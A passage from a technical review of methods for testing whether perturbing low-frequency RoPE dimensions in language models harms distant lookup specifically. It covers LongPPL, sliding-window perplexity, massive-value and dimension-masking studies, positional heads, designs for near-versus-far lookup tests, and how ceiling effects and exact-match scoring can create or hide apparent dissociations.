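Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed such a dilution directly in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*. They used LongEval, a test in which the model must report the number stored on a named line of a long list. Most of the reply repeats the wording of the question, and only the number requires a lookup. As the prompt grew from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the accuracy of one model, CLEX-7B, fell from 82% to 24%. Its perplexity on the number rose from 1.31 to 2.59, while its perplexity on the rest of the reply stayed between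 2.10 and 2.31.

Wu and colleagues ran into a related problem in their study of RoPE frequencies. They extended the context of Llama-2-7B by position interpolation, which compresses the position numbers into the range the model saw in training. On an arithmetic task with 16,384 tokens, interpolation cut overall perplexity from over 100 to 15.38, but perplexity on the digits of the answer was about 16, worse than the 10 that uniform guessing among ten digits would have given.

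### LongPPL and its successors

In a test like LongEval the researcher knows which tokens require distant text. Ordinary prose has no such labels, so Fang and colleagues proposed LongPPL, which uses a separate model, the selector, to find them. The selector predicts each token $x_i$ twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the last $K$ tokens. The difference between the two log-probabilities is

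$$\text{LSD}_i=\ln P_0(x_i\mid \text{all earlier tokens})-\ln P_0(x_i\mid \text{last }K\text{ tokens}),$$

which Fang and colleagues call the long-short difference. A token counts as a key token if this difference exceeds 2 and its log-probability under the full context exceeds −2. In other words, the distant text must make the token at least $e^2\approx 7.4$ times as probable, and the resulting probability must be above 13.5%. LongPPL is then the perplexity of the model under test, $P_\theta$, on the set $\mathcal K$ of key tokens alone:

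$$\text{LongPPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal K}\ln P_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

If distant text raises a name's probability from 0.05 to 0.60, the name passes both conditions. If it raises a rare word's probability from 0.001 to 0.05, the long-short difference is larger, but the word fails the second condition because the selector still gives it a low probability. On LongEval, where the answer tokens are known, the long-short difference alone separated them from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, and both conditions together reached 98.2%.

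Fang and colleagues computed LongPPL for nine models on 50 government reports from the GovReport dataset, with $K=4096$ and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as selector. Its correlation with scores on three long-context benchmarks was −0.96 for LongBench, −0.86 for LongEval and −0.84 for RULER. A negative correlation is desirable because lower perplexity should go with higher scores. The paper reports correlations between −0.18 and 0.33 for plain perplexity on the same texts. The second condition was essential, because without it LongPPL's correlations ranged from −0.34 to 0.11.

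These correlations compare different models, whereas a perturbation study compares a model with an altered version of itself. Plain perplexity may be more reliable for the second kind of comparison. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that several groups found no relation between different models' perplexity and their long-context ability, but that Lu and colleagues later found perplexity to be a useful indicator in a controlled study that extended one base model in several ways. However, *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) examined models that differ in seemingly minor architectural choices and found that neither their pretraining loss nor their loss in long-context training tracked long-context ability. Neither study perturbed attention dimensions, so it remains open whether plain perplexity is adequate for measuring the effects of such perturbations.

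When Fang and colleagues let each model select its own key tokens, eight of the nine models scored between 1.64 and 1.75, and the measure no longer distinguished good long-context models from poor ones. In a perturbation study, the perturbed model is clearly the wrong one to select the tokens, because it might leave out exactly those that the perturbation made it predict worse. The unperturbed version of the same model is a better choice, but it would still introduce a bias, because it would pick tokens that it happened to predict well with the full context, and almost any disturbance would make those predictions worse. Using a different model to select one fixed list of tokens for every condition avoids both problems.

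LongPPL's results also depend on $K$. With $K=4096$, it treats the last 4,096 tokens as short context, so it would find no key tokens in Bayram's passages, which end at that length, and would count a needle 2,000 tokens back as nearby. A study of 4,096-token texts would need a much smaller $K$, such as 256, and the published correlations may not hold there. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares strategies for writing short chains of reasoning. In that comparison, two versions of LongPPL with $K$ at 64 and 256 reached correlations of only 0.60 and 0.62, against 0.82 for plain perplexity. These chains hardly required distant text, so the result is a reason not to use LongPPL on such material, but it is not evidence against using it on long documents.

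The most useful successor for a two-task comparison is *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, October 2026), which pairs LongPPL with a measure called ShortPPL. Both measures use the same documents and the same model run, and differ only in which tokens they score. ShortPPL scores tokens that the selector predicts well from the full context but even better from the last 4,096 tokens alone. In 10,000 GovReport documents cut to about 32,000 tokens each, LongPPL's key tokens made up 1.42% of the text and ShortPPL's made up 25.20%. If all of OLMo-2's extra loss had fallen on a share of tokens as small as 1.42%, the probability of those tokens would have dropped to about 52% of its former value.

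Comparing LongPPL with ShortPPL removes many of the differences between a needle test and perplexity, because both scores use the same units and come from the same prose. Qiao and colleagues used the pair to monitor training, so a perturbation study should adapt it. Distant text made the selector's predictions of ShortPPL's tokens slightly worse, so a perturbation that blocked distant text could improve these predictions and mask real local damage. Tokens that the selector predicts almost equally well with and without distant text would be a more neutral choice. Each document had between 6 and 7,127 of LongPPL's key tokens, so a few documents can dominate the result when researchers pool all key tokens, as Qiao and colleagues did. Error estimates should therefore resample whole documents rather than single tokens.

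### The choice of text and window

Researchers report two different quantities as perplexity. The first is short-context perplexity, where the model sees only a few hundred tokens before each token it predicts, so distant text can't help. The second is perplexity on a long text, which mixes local and distant dependence in proportions that vary with the text and the position. In a 4,096-token passage, only about half the tokens have 2,000 or more tokens before them. Predictions for the other half can't depend on anything as far back as the needle in Bayram's prompts, so averaging over all the tokens dilutes any long-range damage by a further factor of two.

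A sliding window can turn a long-context perplexity measurement into a short-context one. If a window of 4,096 tokens advances by 512 and the researcher scores only the new tokens, each token scored after the first window has at least 3,584 tokens of context. If the window advances by its full length, the first token of every block has no context. If the window holds only 512 tokens, the result is a short-context perplexity, even if the researchers describe it as perplexity on a 32,000-token book.

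Scoring only late tokens gives every scored token a long context. *Jet-Long* (2026), a study of context extension, scored 1,024 tokens after contexts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens in 100 books from PG-19, a collection of public-domain books. If every context starts at the beginning of the book, the scored passage changes with the context length, and some passages are easier to predict than others. Keeping the scored passage fixed and adding earlier text in front of it avoids this problem. Averaging over context lengths brings back the dilution. *Jet-Long* takes the geometric mean of perplexity over six lengths, so a 10% rise at the longest length alone would raise the mean by 1.6%.

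How much distant text helps prediction also depends on the kind of document. Sun and colleagues found that in PG-19 it helps most in literary novels and less in textbooks or magazines. A researcher who measures short-context skill on one corpus and long-context skill on another is therefore also comparing two kinds of writing. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), for example, measures short-context skill on short web documents from the C4 dataset and long-context skill with LongPPL on government reports.

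The choice of text may also explain OLMo-2's low baseline of 2.17. Fang and colleagues tested nine models on GovReport, which is formal and fairly predictable prose, and found plain perplexities between 3.67 and 5.42. The comparison is rough because the models and tokenisers differ, but it would be surprising if ordinary prose gave OLMo-2 a much lower perplexity. Bayram describes the perplexity text only as plain passages. The needle prompts used PG-19, or a fixed substitute text if PG-19 was unavailable, but Bayram doesn't state whether the perplexity passages came from either.

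Repetition could produce such a baseline. If a passage contained the same text three times in a row, with a perplexity of 9 on the first copy and 1.05 on each of the other two, the overall figure would be about 2.15. But the model would predict the later copies by finding and copying the earlier text, so perplexity would measure retrieval and could no longer serve as a local control. With memorised text, by contrast, perplexity may stay low even if the model has lost access to distant text, because a model that knows a famous book from training can continue it from a short prompt. The small rise in OLMo-2 fits memorisation better than distant repetition, although the model could still retrieve most needles at this dose. The safest material is text published after the model's training data ends, with long repeated strings removed.

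### Other local readouts

Researchers can also test local ability with artificial sequences, such as the Tetranacci numbers, but several alternatives stay closer to natural language.

A grammatical minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one point of grammar, for example "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here." The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Because the sentences share almost all their words, the effects of vocabulary and topic cancel out, and the difference in log-probability is a graded score that can reveal damage before the model starts to prefer the incorrect sentence. Minimal pairs are local, but they require hardly any lookup of particular facts. They are also easy for a good model, so its accuracy may be at ceiling. Unchanged performance shows that the model has kept its grammar, but not that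 it can still use nearby text.

Short questions test more abilities at once, but their scores can stay stable while retrieval changes. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on long texts, once with the ordinary training loss and once with a loss that gives more weight to tokens that depend on distant text. Average accuracy on six short benchmarks was 36.9% in both cases, while retrieval accuracy on LongEval was 24% with the ordinary loss and 46% with the weighted one. Researchers running a perturbation study hope to find this pattern, but the low scores on the short benchmarks make it less convincing. Random guessing on a four-option question gives 25%, so a model that starts at 37% has little room to get worse. Some short questions also test knowledge stored in the weights, while others require the model to find an answer in a paragraph.

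The most informative alternative returns to the method of Khandelwal and colleagues. The researcher leaves the last few hundred tokens intact, shuffles everything before them, and measures how much the loss on the next tokens rises. That rise is the benefit the model had been getting from the order of the distant text. Measuring it with and without the perturbation distinguishes cases that have identical perplexity on normal text, as these invented losses show:

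| Condition | Loss, distant text intact | Loss, distant text shuffled | Benefit of distant order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 2.00 | 2.06 | 0.06 |
| Perturbation A | 2.05 | 2.06 | 0.01 |
| Perturbation B | 2.05 | 2.11 | 0.06 |

Both perturbations raise perplexity on the normal text by about 5%, so the shuffled condition is needed to tell them apart. Perturbation A removes most of the benefit of distant text without affecting local prediction, while B damages local prediction but doesn't change the benefit of distant text.

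The measured benefit of distant text depends on how the researcher disrupts it. Shuffling single words destroys phrases but keeps the topic and the names, so earlier mentions of a person or place can still improve the model's predictions. Replacing the distant text with text from another document removes that help too, but may introduce misleading names. Deleting the distant text spreads attention over fewer tokens, which can improve local prediction for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

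## Is the difference due to distance, or to using the context at all?

Needle retrieval always requires a lookup, whereas predicting ordinary text mostly doesn't. A perturbation that harms only needle retrieval may therefore have removed distant lookup, or lookup altogether. Adding a third task, the same kind of lookup over a short distance, tells these cases apart:

| What the model has lost | Distant lookup | Nearby lookup | No lookup |
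|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup over long distances | Fails | Works | Works |
| Lookup over any distance | Fails | Fails | Works |
| General ability | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A study that uses only needle retrieval and perplexity leaves the middle column empty. *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings through Frequency Entropy* (2026) notes that earlier studies reached conflicting findings about the roles of high- and low-frequency dimensions. This gap may explain some of the conflict, and three of the earlier studies have results that help fill it.

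### A lookup that fails within 128 tokens

In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues chose which dimensions to perturb by the size of their values instead of by frequency. They call a query or key coordinate massive if its size over the whole prompt is more than five times the average for its head. Massive values cluster in the same few dimensions across heads. The researchers place these dimensions at the low-frequency end in the main text, but call the same bands in Llama and Qwen "high-frequency regions" in the appendix. The main text is probably right, since Chiang and Yogatama found that query weights in Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 tend to grow towards the low-frequency end.

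While the model read the prompt, Jin and colleagues replaced the largest value in each head's query and key with the mean of all the query or key values. The mean of so many positive and negative numbers is probably close to zero, which would explain why zeroing gave nearly the same results. They left the model alone while it wrote its answer because, by their account, perturbing that stage too would compromise its basic language ability. These are some of the results, in percent correct before and after the perturbation:

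| Task | Score from guessing | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey, at most 128 tokens | about 0 | 100 → 2.0 | 100 → 9.0 | 100 → 9.0 |
| GSM8K (school math) | about 0 | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| IMDB (is a film review positive?) | about 50 | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| City locations, true or false | about 50 | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
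| Facts about art, yes or no | about 50 | 84.0 → 68.0 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |

The passkey in these prompts is never more than 128 tokens away, and in the paper's printed example it appears twice at the very end of the prompt. This is a nearby lookup by any reasonable definition, yet it failed almost completely. In an even shorter task, the model read two premises such as A > B and B > C and chose the relation between A and C from three options. Accuracy there also collapsed, from 77% to 3% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 12% in Mistral-7B.

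Distance therefore can't explain the pattern. The tasks where performance collapsed require the model to use information in the prompt, while the fact questions can be answered from knowledge stored in the weights. Jin and colleagues make the same distinction. However, if they had used a 4,000-token passkey prompt and the same fact questions, the scores would have looked just like evidence for long-range dimensions.

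Their most persuasive evidence comes from a test in which context and stored knowledge conflict. The prompt states that New York has become a city in the United Kingdom, then asks whether it is still in the United States. The unperturbed Llama and Qwen models gave the real-world answer about half the time. The perturbed models did so clearly more often, apparently because they ignored the false statement just before the question. General damage should instead have pushed their scores towards chance. However, the perturbed models might just have favoured "yes", and ruling that out would require a count of yes and no answers.

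The split between context and knowledge is also less sharp than it appears from the raw scores. Guessing gives about 50% on the fact questions and almost nothing on the passkey task. Llama kept 77% of its advantage over guessing on the city questions but only 32% on the art questions. Even a fact question uses some context, because the model has to read which city or painter the question is about.

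On IMDB the perturbed models scored far below chance, which shows that they had mostly stopped answering "positive" or "negative". In the printed examples, Gemma's output discusses the user's supposed plans to make a film, and Llama's continues the review. The instruction to answer "positive" or "negative" is also part of the context, so the models had lost something broader than the ability to find a planted fact. Llama's perplexity also rose, from 4.17 to 8.35 on GSM8K and from 8.38 to 112.61 on IMDB. The paper seems to measure perplexity on the models' own answers, so these figures aren't comparable with Bayram's rise of 0.9%. Still, a researcher who paired passkey retrieval with this measure would have seen damage to both rather than a dissociation.

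The context tasks may also just be more fragile. Jin and colleagues tested GPTQ, a method that stores a model's weights with fewer bits and doesn't protect massive values. Under GPTQ, Llama's scores on GSM8K and a second math test fell to about 75% of their normal level, while its scores on facts held up. They take this as further evidence for the role of massive values. But rounding the weights disturbs the whole model, so the result could equally mean that almost any disturbance harms multi-step math before it harms yes-or-no questions.

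### Is replacing the smallest values a fair control?

For comparison, Jin and colleagues replaced the smallest values in each head with the same mean. Scores hardly changed, even when they replaced up to 20 values per head. They conclude that the model needs the massive values to understand context.

The control is too weak for that conclusion, because it barely changes the attention scores. In an invented head with 128 dimensions, where one coordinate of both the query and the key is 10 and all the others are 1, the dot product is $10\times10+127=227$. Setting the large coordinate to zero removes 100, or 44% of the score. Setting one of the others to zero removes 0.4%, and setting 20 of them to zero removes 9%. The smallest values in a real head are closer to zero than a typical value, so replacing them would remove even less. Almost any model would still perform well after such a small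 change, whether or not massive values have a special function.

It is also unclear which values the control replaced. The printed formula selects the most negative value, which might be large in magnitude, but Jin and colleagues describe the replaced values as non-massive, which suggests they meant the values nearest zero. In one variant on Gemma, they replaced the smallest values with a maximum instead of a mean, and passkey accuracy stayed at 100%. They don't specify which maximum they used. If it was the maximum of all the query or key values, the perturbation was strong and the result partly answers the objection.

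A fairer control would perturb other dimensions but change the attention weights by the same amount as the main perturbation. The researcher could zero more and more high-frequency dimensions until the average change in attention weights matched, then compare the task scores. This test is worth running because Bayram's control, which zeroed the highest-norm dimensions, left needle recall at 1.00. However, that control covered only 30 heads, whereas Jin and colleagues' formula applies to every head.

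The weak control matters for the claim that massive values are special, but it doesn't affect the comparison between tasks. The passkey prompts and the city questions received the same perturbation, and only the passkey score collapsed.

### Massive values in models without RoPE

Jin and colleagues argue that RoPE causes the concentration of massive values. They found it in every RoPE model they examined and in none of the others, which included GPT-2, OPT and Jamba. The closest comparison is between GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX, which they describe as sharing an architecture except for RoPE. Only GPT-NeoX has the concentrated bands. The bands look much the same before and after the rotation step, so the model must learn them in training, rather than rotation creating them at run time.

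In a follow-up experiment, they disrupted the largest values in two models without RoPE:

| Model | GSM8K | City locations |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 5.0 → 2.0 | 76.0 → 60.1 |
| Jamba-1.5-mini | 72.8 → 50.2 | 96.5 → 75.2 |

Accuracy fell on both tasks in both models. Jin and colleagues infer that large values in models without RoPE combine positional and semantic information, whereas RoPE lets a model separate the two. The results give little support for this. OPT could hardly solve any GSM8K problems before the perturbation, so its three-point drop is almost no evidence. On city locations, the two models lost 16 and 21 points, which is within the range of 11 to 23 points that the RoPE models lost.

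Jamba did differ in losing only 31% of its GSM8K score, compared with 81% to 95% in the RoPE models. Its architecture offers a simpler explanation than a blend of information. Only one in eight of its layers uses attention, and the rest are Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a running summary of the text. Perturbing queries and keys can't reach those layers, so Jamba may have kept much of its access to the context for reasons unrelated to RoPE. A cleaner comparison would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with RoPE and one without, and test both on nearby lookup.

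### Moving the answer among twenty documents

Chiang and Yogatama varied distance directly. Following the set-up of *Lost in the Middle*, they gave each model 20 documents and a question that only one of them answers. They put that document first, tenth or twentieth, with the question after all the documents. The prompt length, the number of irrelevant documents and the question stay the same, so this comes much closer to isolating distance than comparing passkeys with perplexity.

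They then masked 16 of the 128 dimensions per head, in the heads that attend most to the documents. The published version of the paper, in the *Findings* of the 2025 ACL conference, adds a test on GSM8K:

| Model | Dimensions masked | Answer in 1st document | 10th | 20th | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 60.5 | 53.2 | 48.6 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 high-frequency | 60.8 | 53.8 | 50.3 | 59.8 |
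| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 low-frequency | 13.8 | 17.3 | 52.0 | 0.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | None | 59.3 | 53.5 | 57.2 | 64.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 16 low-frequency | 42.2 | 40.1 | 56.1 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 60.4 | 57.1 | 58.6 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 low-frequency | 19.6 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 6.1 |

Llama lost more than three quarters of its accuracy when the answer was in the first document and none when it was in the last. To measure how far the damage depends on position, we can subtract the loss for the twentieth document from the loss for the first:

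$$(60.5-13.8)-(48.6-52.0)=50.1\ \text{points}.$$

The same calculation gives 16.0 points for OLMo and 1.7 for Qwen. With 2,655 questions at each position, the standard error of such a difference is about two points. The damage clearly depends on position in Llama and OLMo, and there is no sign that it does in Qwen.

Qwen may have failed at every distance because masking 16 dimensions damaged it too badly. Bayram also found Qwen2.5-7B far more sensitive than OLMo-2 to the loss of its slow pairs. Masking 32 dimensions can't show whether distance matters, because Qwen then scored below 1% at all three positions. Masking fewer, such as 4 or 8, might reveal a difference between near and far. Qwen's published results, though, fit the second row of the opening table at least as well as the first.

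Even Llama's result can be explained without a loss of the ability to reach distant text. The masked model may have been unable to tell which document matched the question, and answered from the twentieth and last one, which comes directly before the question. It would then do well only when the answer was in that document. This roughly fits the results, since accuracy was normal when the answer was in the twentieth document and low when it was in the first or tenth. The model's wrong answers could test this explanation. If they come mostly from the last document, Llama had lost its ability to select a document by content and kept only a preference for recent text.

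### A short task that collapsed

The GSM8K results are hard to explain by distance. GSM8K consists of short math problems with no distant text, yet masking the low-frequency dimensions cut Llama's score from 59.7% to 0.9%. In the February 2025 preprint, which didn't include this test, Chiang and Yogatama concluded that the low-frequency dimensions are crucial for long-distance attention but matter less at shorter distances. Reviewers then suggested adding a task without long context. The published version still refers to long-distance retrieval in its title, but it drops the earlier conclusion and calls the dimensions crucial "even for GSM8k, which does not involve long-context modeling".

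Llama could still answer from the last document but couldn't solve short math problems, probably because the math takes more steps. Answering from a document may take only one successful lookup, whereas a math solution needs the right quantity at every step. If a typical solution involves ten lookups and the masked model gets each one right two thirds of the time, it gets all ten right in only $(2/3)^{10}\approx 1.7\%$ of cases. A moderate loss of reliability at short distances would then be enough to ruin the GSM8K score, even if a single lookup still succeeded fairly often.

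Results from the larger OLMo-2-32B show how easily such a comparison can reverse. Chiang and Yogatama tested this model only with the answer in the first document:

| Low-frequency dimensions masked per head | Answer in 1st document | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.0 | 83.3 |
| 16 | 56.5 | 74.8 |
| 32 | 50.1 | 21.8 |
| 64 | 43.1 | 1.4 |

Perturbing 16 dimensions lowered the question-answering score by 28% and the GSM8K score by only 10%, so the dimensions look long-range. Perturbing 32 lowered the scores by 36% and 74%, so GSM8K, the short task, lost more. The distance between the facts and the question was the same in both cases, so the reversal came from a change in how well each task tolerated the perturbation.

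Chiang and Yogatama's explanation of why models favour slow pairs also gives reason to expect damage at short range. They trained a small attention model to retrieve values by matching queries to keys, at positions up to 2,048. With RoPE, the trained model relied mainly on the slow pairs, and removing the fastest dimensions barely changed its loss. Without RoPE, it showed no such preference. Their argument that fast pairs are unreliable requires the distance to be unpredictable, but not long. At base 500,000, the nine fastest pairs complete at least three turns within 100 tokens. They are therefore already unreliable for finding a number somewhere in a short math problem, and the model has to rely more on the slower pairs.

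It is unclear which dimensions the masks removed. Chiang and Yogatama write in a footnote that software reorders the dimensions for efficiency and that they assume an order from fastest to slowest. They don't state whether the masking code used that order, and Bayram lists an explicit frequency ordering as an addition to their experiment. In Chiang and Yogatama's plots, importance tends to rise across all 128 dimensions. In storage order it should rise twice, once in each half, so they probably reordered the data at least for plotting. If the masks did follow storage order, the comparison would still be between slow and fast pairs, but each mask would have removed one dimension from each of 16 pairs instead of both dimensions from each of eight.

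### Positional heads and passkeys of every length

Hong and colleagues perturbed whole heads instead of single dimensions. For each pair of tokens with a high attention score, they calculated how much every rotary pair contributed to the score, then used these contributions to compute a weighted average that they call the "dominant dimension". In some heads, the dominant dimension shifts with the distance between the tokens. They measured this relationship with a rank correlation and called the most strongly correlated heads "positional heads". They then set the output of the top 5% or 10% of heads to zero and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of random heads.

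In a Llama-2-7B model with context extended by YaRN, removing the positional heads lowered passkey accuracy uniformly across all lengths, while removing random heads did not. Hong and colleagues take the uniform decline as a sign that positional heads are highly sensitive to distance.

If the heads specifically supported distant lookup, the damage should grow with the length of the text, because a passkey in a longer text is on average farther from the question. A uniform decline suggests that the heads support lookup at every length tested. They might still matter only beyond a certain distance, if that distance is shorter than those in the shortest test. Placing a passkey a few dozen tokens before the question would show whether the heads also matter at short distances.

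The result does fit their reading in a weaker sense. By definition, a positional head's dominant dimension changes with distance, so the head responds to distance in that sense. It might use faster pairs for nearby tokens and slower pairs for distant ones, and be useful at every distance. Removing it would then cause the same damage at every distance. But such a head isn't specialised for long range, and the experiment can't show which of its dimensions matter, because zeroing its output removes all their contributions together.

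The appendix contains evidence that points the other way. It lists question-answering scores by input length for two models with extended context, one using SelfExtend and the other CLEX. These are the scores on HotpotQA, whose questions draw on Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Heads zeroed | Up to 4k | 4k to 8k | Over 8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfExtend | None | 45.5 | 41.9 | 40.2 |
| SelfExtend | Random 10% | 44.0 | 39.4 | 31.7 |
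| SelfExtend | Positional, top 10% | 33.4 | 14.6 | 5.5 |
| CLEX | None | 21.4 | 23.9 | 28.0 |
| CLEX | Random 10% | 25.9 | 24.7 | 29.6 |
| CLEX | Positional, top 10% | 21.5 | 22.2 | 24.3 |

With SelfExtend, the damage grows steeply with length, as we would expect if the heads had a long-range role. With CLEX, there is hardly any damage at any length, and on another test, 2WikiMQA, the score on inputs over 8k rose from 9.0 to 12.8 after the same heads were removed.

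Even the SelfExtend result can't be attributed to distance alone. The short and long inputs contain different questions and documents, and the long ones exceed the model's original 4k training length. SelfExtend handles such inputs by giving groups of distant tokens the same position number, which may make the model more vulnerable to further damage. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, zeroing a random 5% of heads cut the score on inputs over 8k from 21.4 to 5.3, almost as low as the 4.6 from zeroing the top 5% of positional heads. On long inputs, this model is evidently vulnerable to the loss of many kinds of heads.

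### The same lookup, near and far

The remedy is to keep the operation the same and change only the distance. For example, the passphrase can be placed either 50 or 3,000 tokens before the question, in a text of the same total length. The model then copies the same kind of string and has the same amount of irrelevant text in its context in both cases. The measure, as for Llama above, is the drop caused by the perturbation at the far position minus the drop at the near position.

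With a single passphrase, however, a model could succeed by copying anything that looks like a code. If the text contains one distant and one nearby code, a model that always copies the latest one would score 0% far and 100% near, which looks exactly like a loss of distant lookup. Placing two facts at each distance avoids this problem:

> [text] Locker 12 opens with 7KQ2M. Locker 40 opens with P4X9D. [about 3,000 tokens of text] Locker 52 opens with H8T3W. Locker 77 opens with Z6B1N. [about 50 tokens of text] Which code opens locker 40?

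To test nearby lookup, the researcher changes only the locker number in the question. The text, its length and the competing codes stay identical. Across prompts, the locker numbers and codes should rotate through all four places, so that no place is easier because of the particular code it holds. Different kinds of damage then predict different scores:

| State of the perturbed model | Far | Near |
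|---|---|---|
| Matches locker numbers, but only in nearby text | about 0% | about 100% |
| Can't match numbers and copies the latest code | 0% | 50% |
| Can't match numbers and picks one of the four codes at random | 25% | 25% |

Wrong answers are also informative. A model that gives locker 12's code when asked about locker 40 has retrieved information from the right part of the text but confused the two lockers. If it gives locker 77's code, it probably retrieved nothing from the distant text.

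The same prompt can also be used for the task without lookup. Replacing the last question with "What is the capital of Japan?" shows whether the model can still read a question and answer from stored knowledge with the rest of the prompt unchanged. An open question is better here than the yes-or-no format of Jin and colleagues, because a guess is rarely right. The three questions cover the three columns of the opening table.

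Distance is still confounded with position, because in a text of fixed length the facts farthest from the question are also closest to the beginning. Adding text before the first locker moves the facts away from the beginning without changing their distance from the question. If the score for distant lockers stays the same, being near the beginning is unlikely to explain the effect. A full factorial design can then vary total length and the number of competing codes separately.

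Much of this would require little new work, because Bayram's detection of retrieval heads already placed the needle at five positions, from 10% to 90% of the way through the text. The main perturbation tests kept it in the middle. In a 4,096-token context, the first and last of the five positions are about 3,700 and 400 tokens from the end. Zeroing the slow pairs with the needle at each of these two positions, and at a third only 50 tokens from the question, would show whether the loss of recall in OLMo-2 depends on distance.

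## How can difficulty and scoring create or hide a split?

Using the same lookup at short and long range makes the two tasks much more alike, but the long-range version is often still harder, so the two scores start from different levels. The starting level matters because scores don't fall in proportion to ability. A score stays near its maximum while the model has more ability than the task needs, falls quickly once that surplus is gone, and then stays near zero as the model loses more.

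### The same loss on three tasks

Suppose a single number $x$ describes how well a model can look things up, and each task has a difficulty $d$. The probability of a correct answer follows a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-d)}}$$

A perturbation lowers $x$ from 6 to 4. On three invented tasks, the scores change as follows:

| Task | Difficulty $d$ | Before | After | Drop (points) |
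|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 |
| Medium | 5 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 |
| Hard | 10 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.6 |

With 200 prompts, the perturbation would cause about three extra failures on the easy task, and a researcher might well report no effect. If the easy task is a lookup 50 tokens back and the medium one is a lookup 3,000 tokens back, the result looks like a loss of long-range lookup, even though both tasks depend on the same ability, which fell by the same amount.

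The curve can also hide a real difference. Suppose a perturbation harms distant lookup four times as much as nearby lookup. The distant task is easy, and $x-d$ falls from 8 to 4, so its score drops by less than 2 points. The nearby task starts near the middle of the curve, and $x-d$ falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so its score drops by 24 points. A researcher who compared the two drops would wrongly conclude that the dimensions matter more for nearby lookup.

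Standard benchmarks tend to produce the first error. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) contains 13 synthetic long-context tasks, deliberately chosen so that most models do well at 4,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 95.5% at that length and 77.0% at 128,000. If we treat each average as a point on the logistic curve, a 1.5-unit loss of ability would lower the first score to 82.6% and the second to 42.8%. The score would fall by 34 points on the long texts and 13 on the short ones, even though the loss of ability was the same. An average over 13 tasks doesn't follow one curve, so the exact numbers mean little, but any general damage will tend to look long-range on such a benchmark.

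### Five characters, all or nothing

Exact-match scoring bends the curve further. If the model copies each of the five characters in Bayram's code correctly with probability $p$, and errors are independent, recall is

$$R=p^5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=R^{1/5}.$$

Under this assumption, OLMo-2's recall of 0.885 after losing 16 low-frequency dimensions corresponds to an accuracy of 0.976 per character, and its recall of 0.175 after losing 32 corresponds to 0.706. Recall falls by 71 points between the two conditions, while accuracy per character falls by 27. Exact match therefore exaggerates the collapse but doesn't create it, since the error rate per character still rises about twelvefold.

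The length of the code also affects the result. These are the exact-match scores for the same two accuracies per character:

| Accuracy per character | 1 character | 5 characters | 7 characters | 32 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.976 | 97.6% | 88.5% | 84% | 46% |
| 0.706 | 70.6% | 17.5% | 9% | about 0% |

RULER uses both seven-digit numbers and 32-digit identifiers (UUIDs) as needles. If accuracy fell to 0.976 per character, the damage would look negligible with a one-character code and severe with a UUID.

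However, independence is a strong assumption, because a model may either copy the whole code or miss it altogether. If OLMo-2 found the code in 88.5% of prompts and otherwise guessed among 36 letters and digits, its accuracy per character would be about 0.888, compared with 0.976 under independence. At the larger dose, the figures would be 0.198 and 0.706. Counting the correct characters in the wrong answers would easily show which assumption fits. If the errors are all-or-nothing, exact match is the right measure and the steep fall isn't an artefact of the code's length.

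Both kinds of error occur in practice. Hsieh and colleagues found that Yi-34B, which has a claimed context of 200,000 tokens, sometimes failed to return all 32 digits of a UUID in very long texts. When they filled the haystack with other needles, the model often returned values located near the correct one. Bayram acknowledges a related scoring effect in an experiment that silences whole heads. A model that can no longer copy cannot produce the passphrase, so the contrast with silencing random heads is "near-binary by construction".

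### Scoring the probability of the answer

A graded alternative is to score the log-probability of the correct answer. The researcher feeds the model the correct code one token at a time, records the probability it assigns to each next token, and adds up the logarithms. The effects of errors on individual tokens then add instead of multiplying as the code gets longer, and an answer with one doubtful character is no longer scored the same as a complete miss.

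Log-probability still hides damage near the ceiling. To see why, take an answer of one token with a single rival. The model's output layer gives each a raw score, called a logit, and the margin is the correct token's logit minus the rival's. In each row below, a perturbation lowers the margin by 3:

| Margin | Probability of the correct token | Top-ranked token | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
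| 10 → 7 | 99.995% → 99.9% | correct → correct | 0.0009 |
| 1 → −2 | 73% → 12% | correct → wrong | 1.81 |
| −5 → −8 | 0.7% → 0.03% | wrong → wrong | 2.99 |

If the model always outputs its top-ranked token, exact match detects only the second change. Log-probability detects the second and third. The margin shows the same loss in all three rows, so it is the most useful readout when the unperturbed model makes no errors. It could show whether zeroing 16 dimensions in a single head had any effect in Bayram's first runs, where recall stayed at 1.00 in every run. The margin is arguably the natural scale here because contributions from different parts of the model roughly add up in the logits, but it is still a choice.

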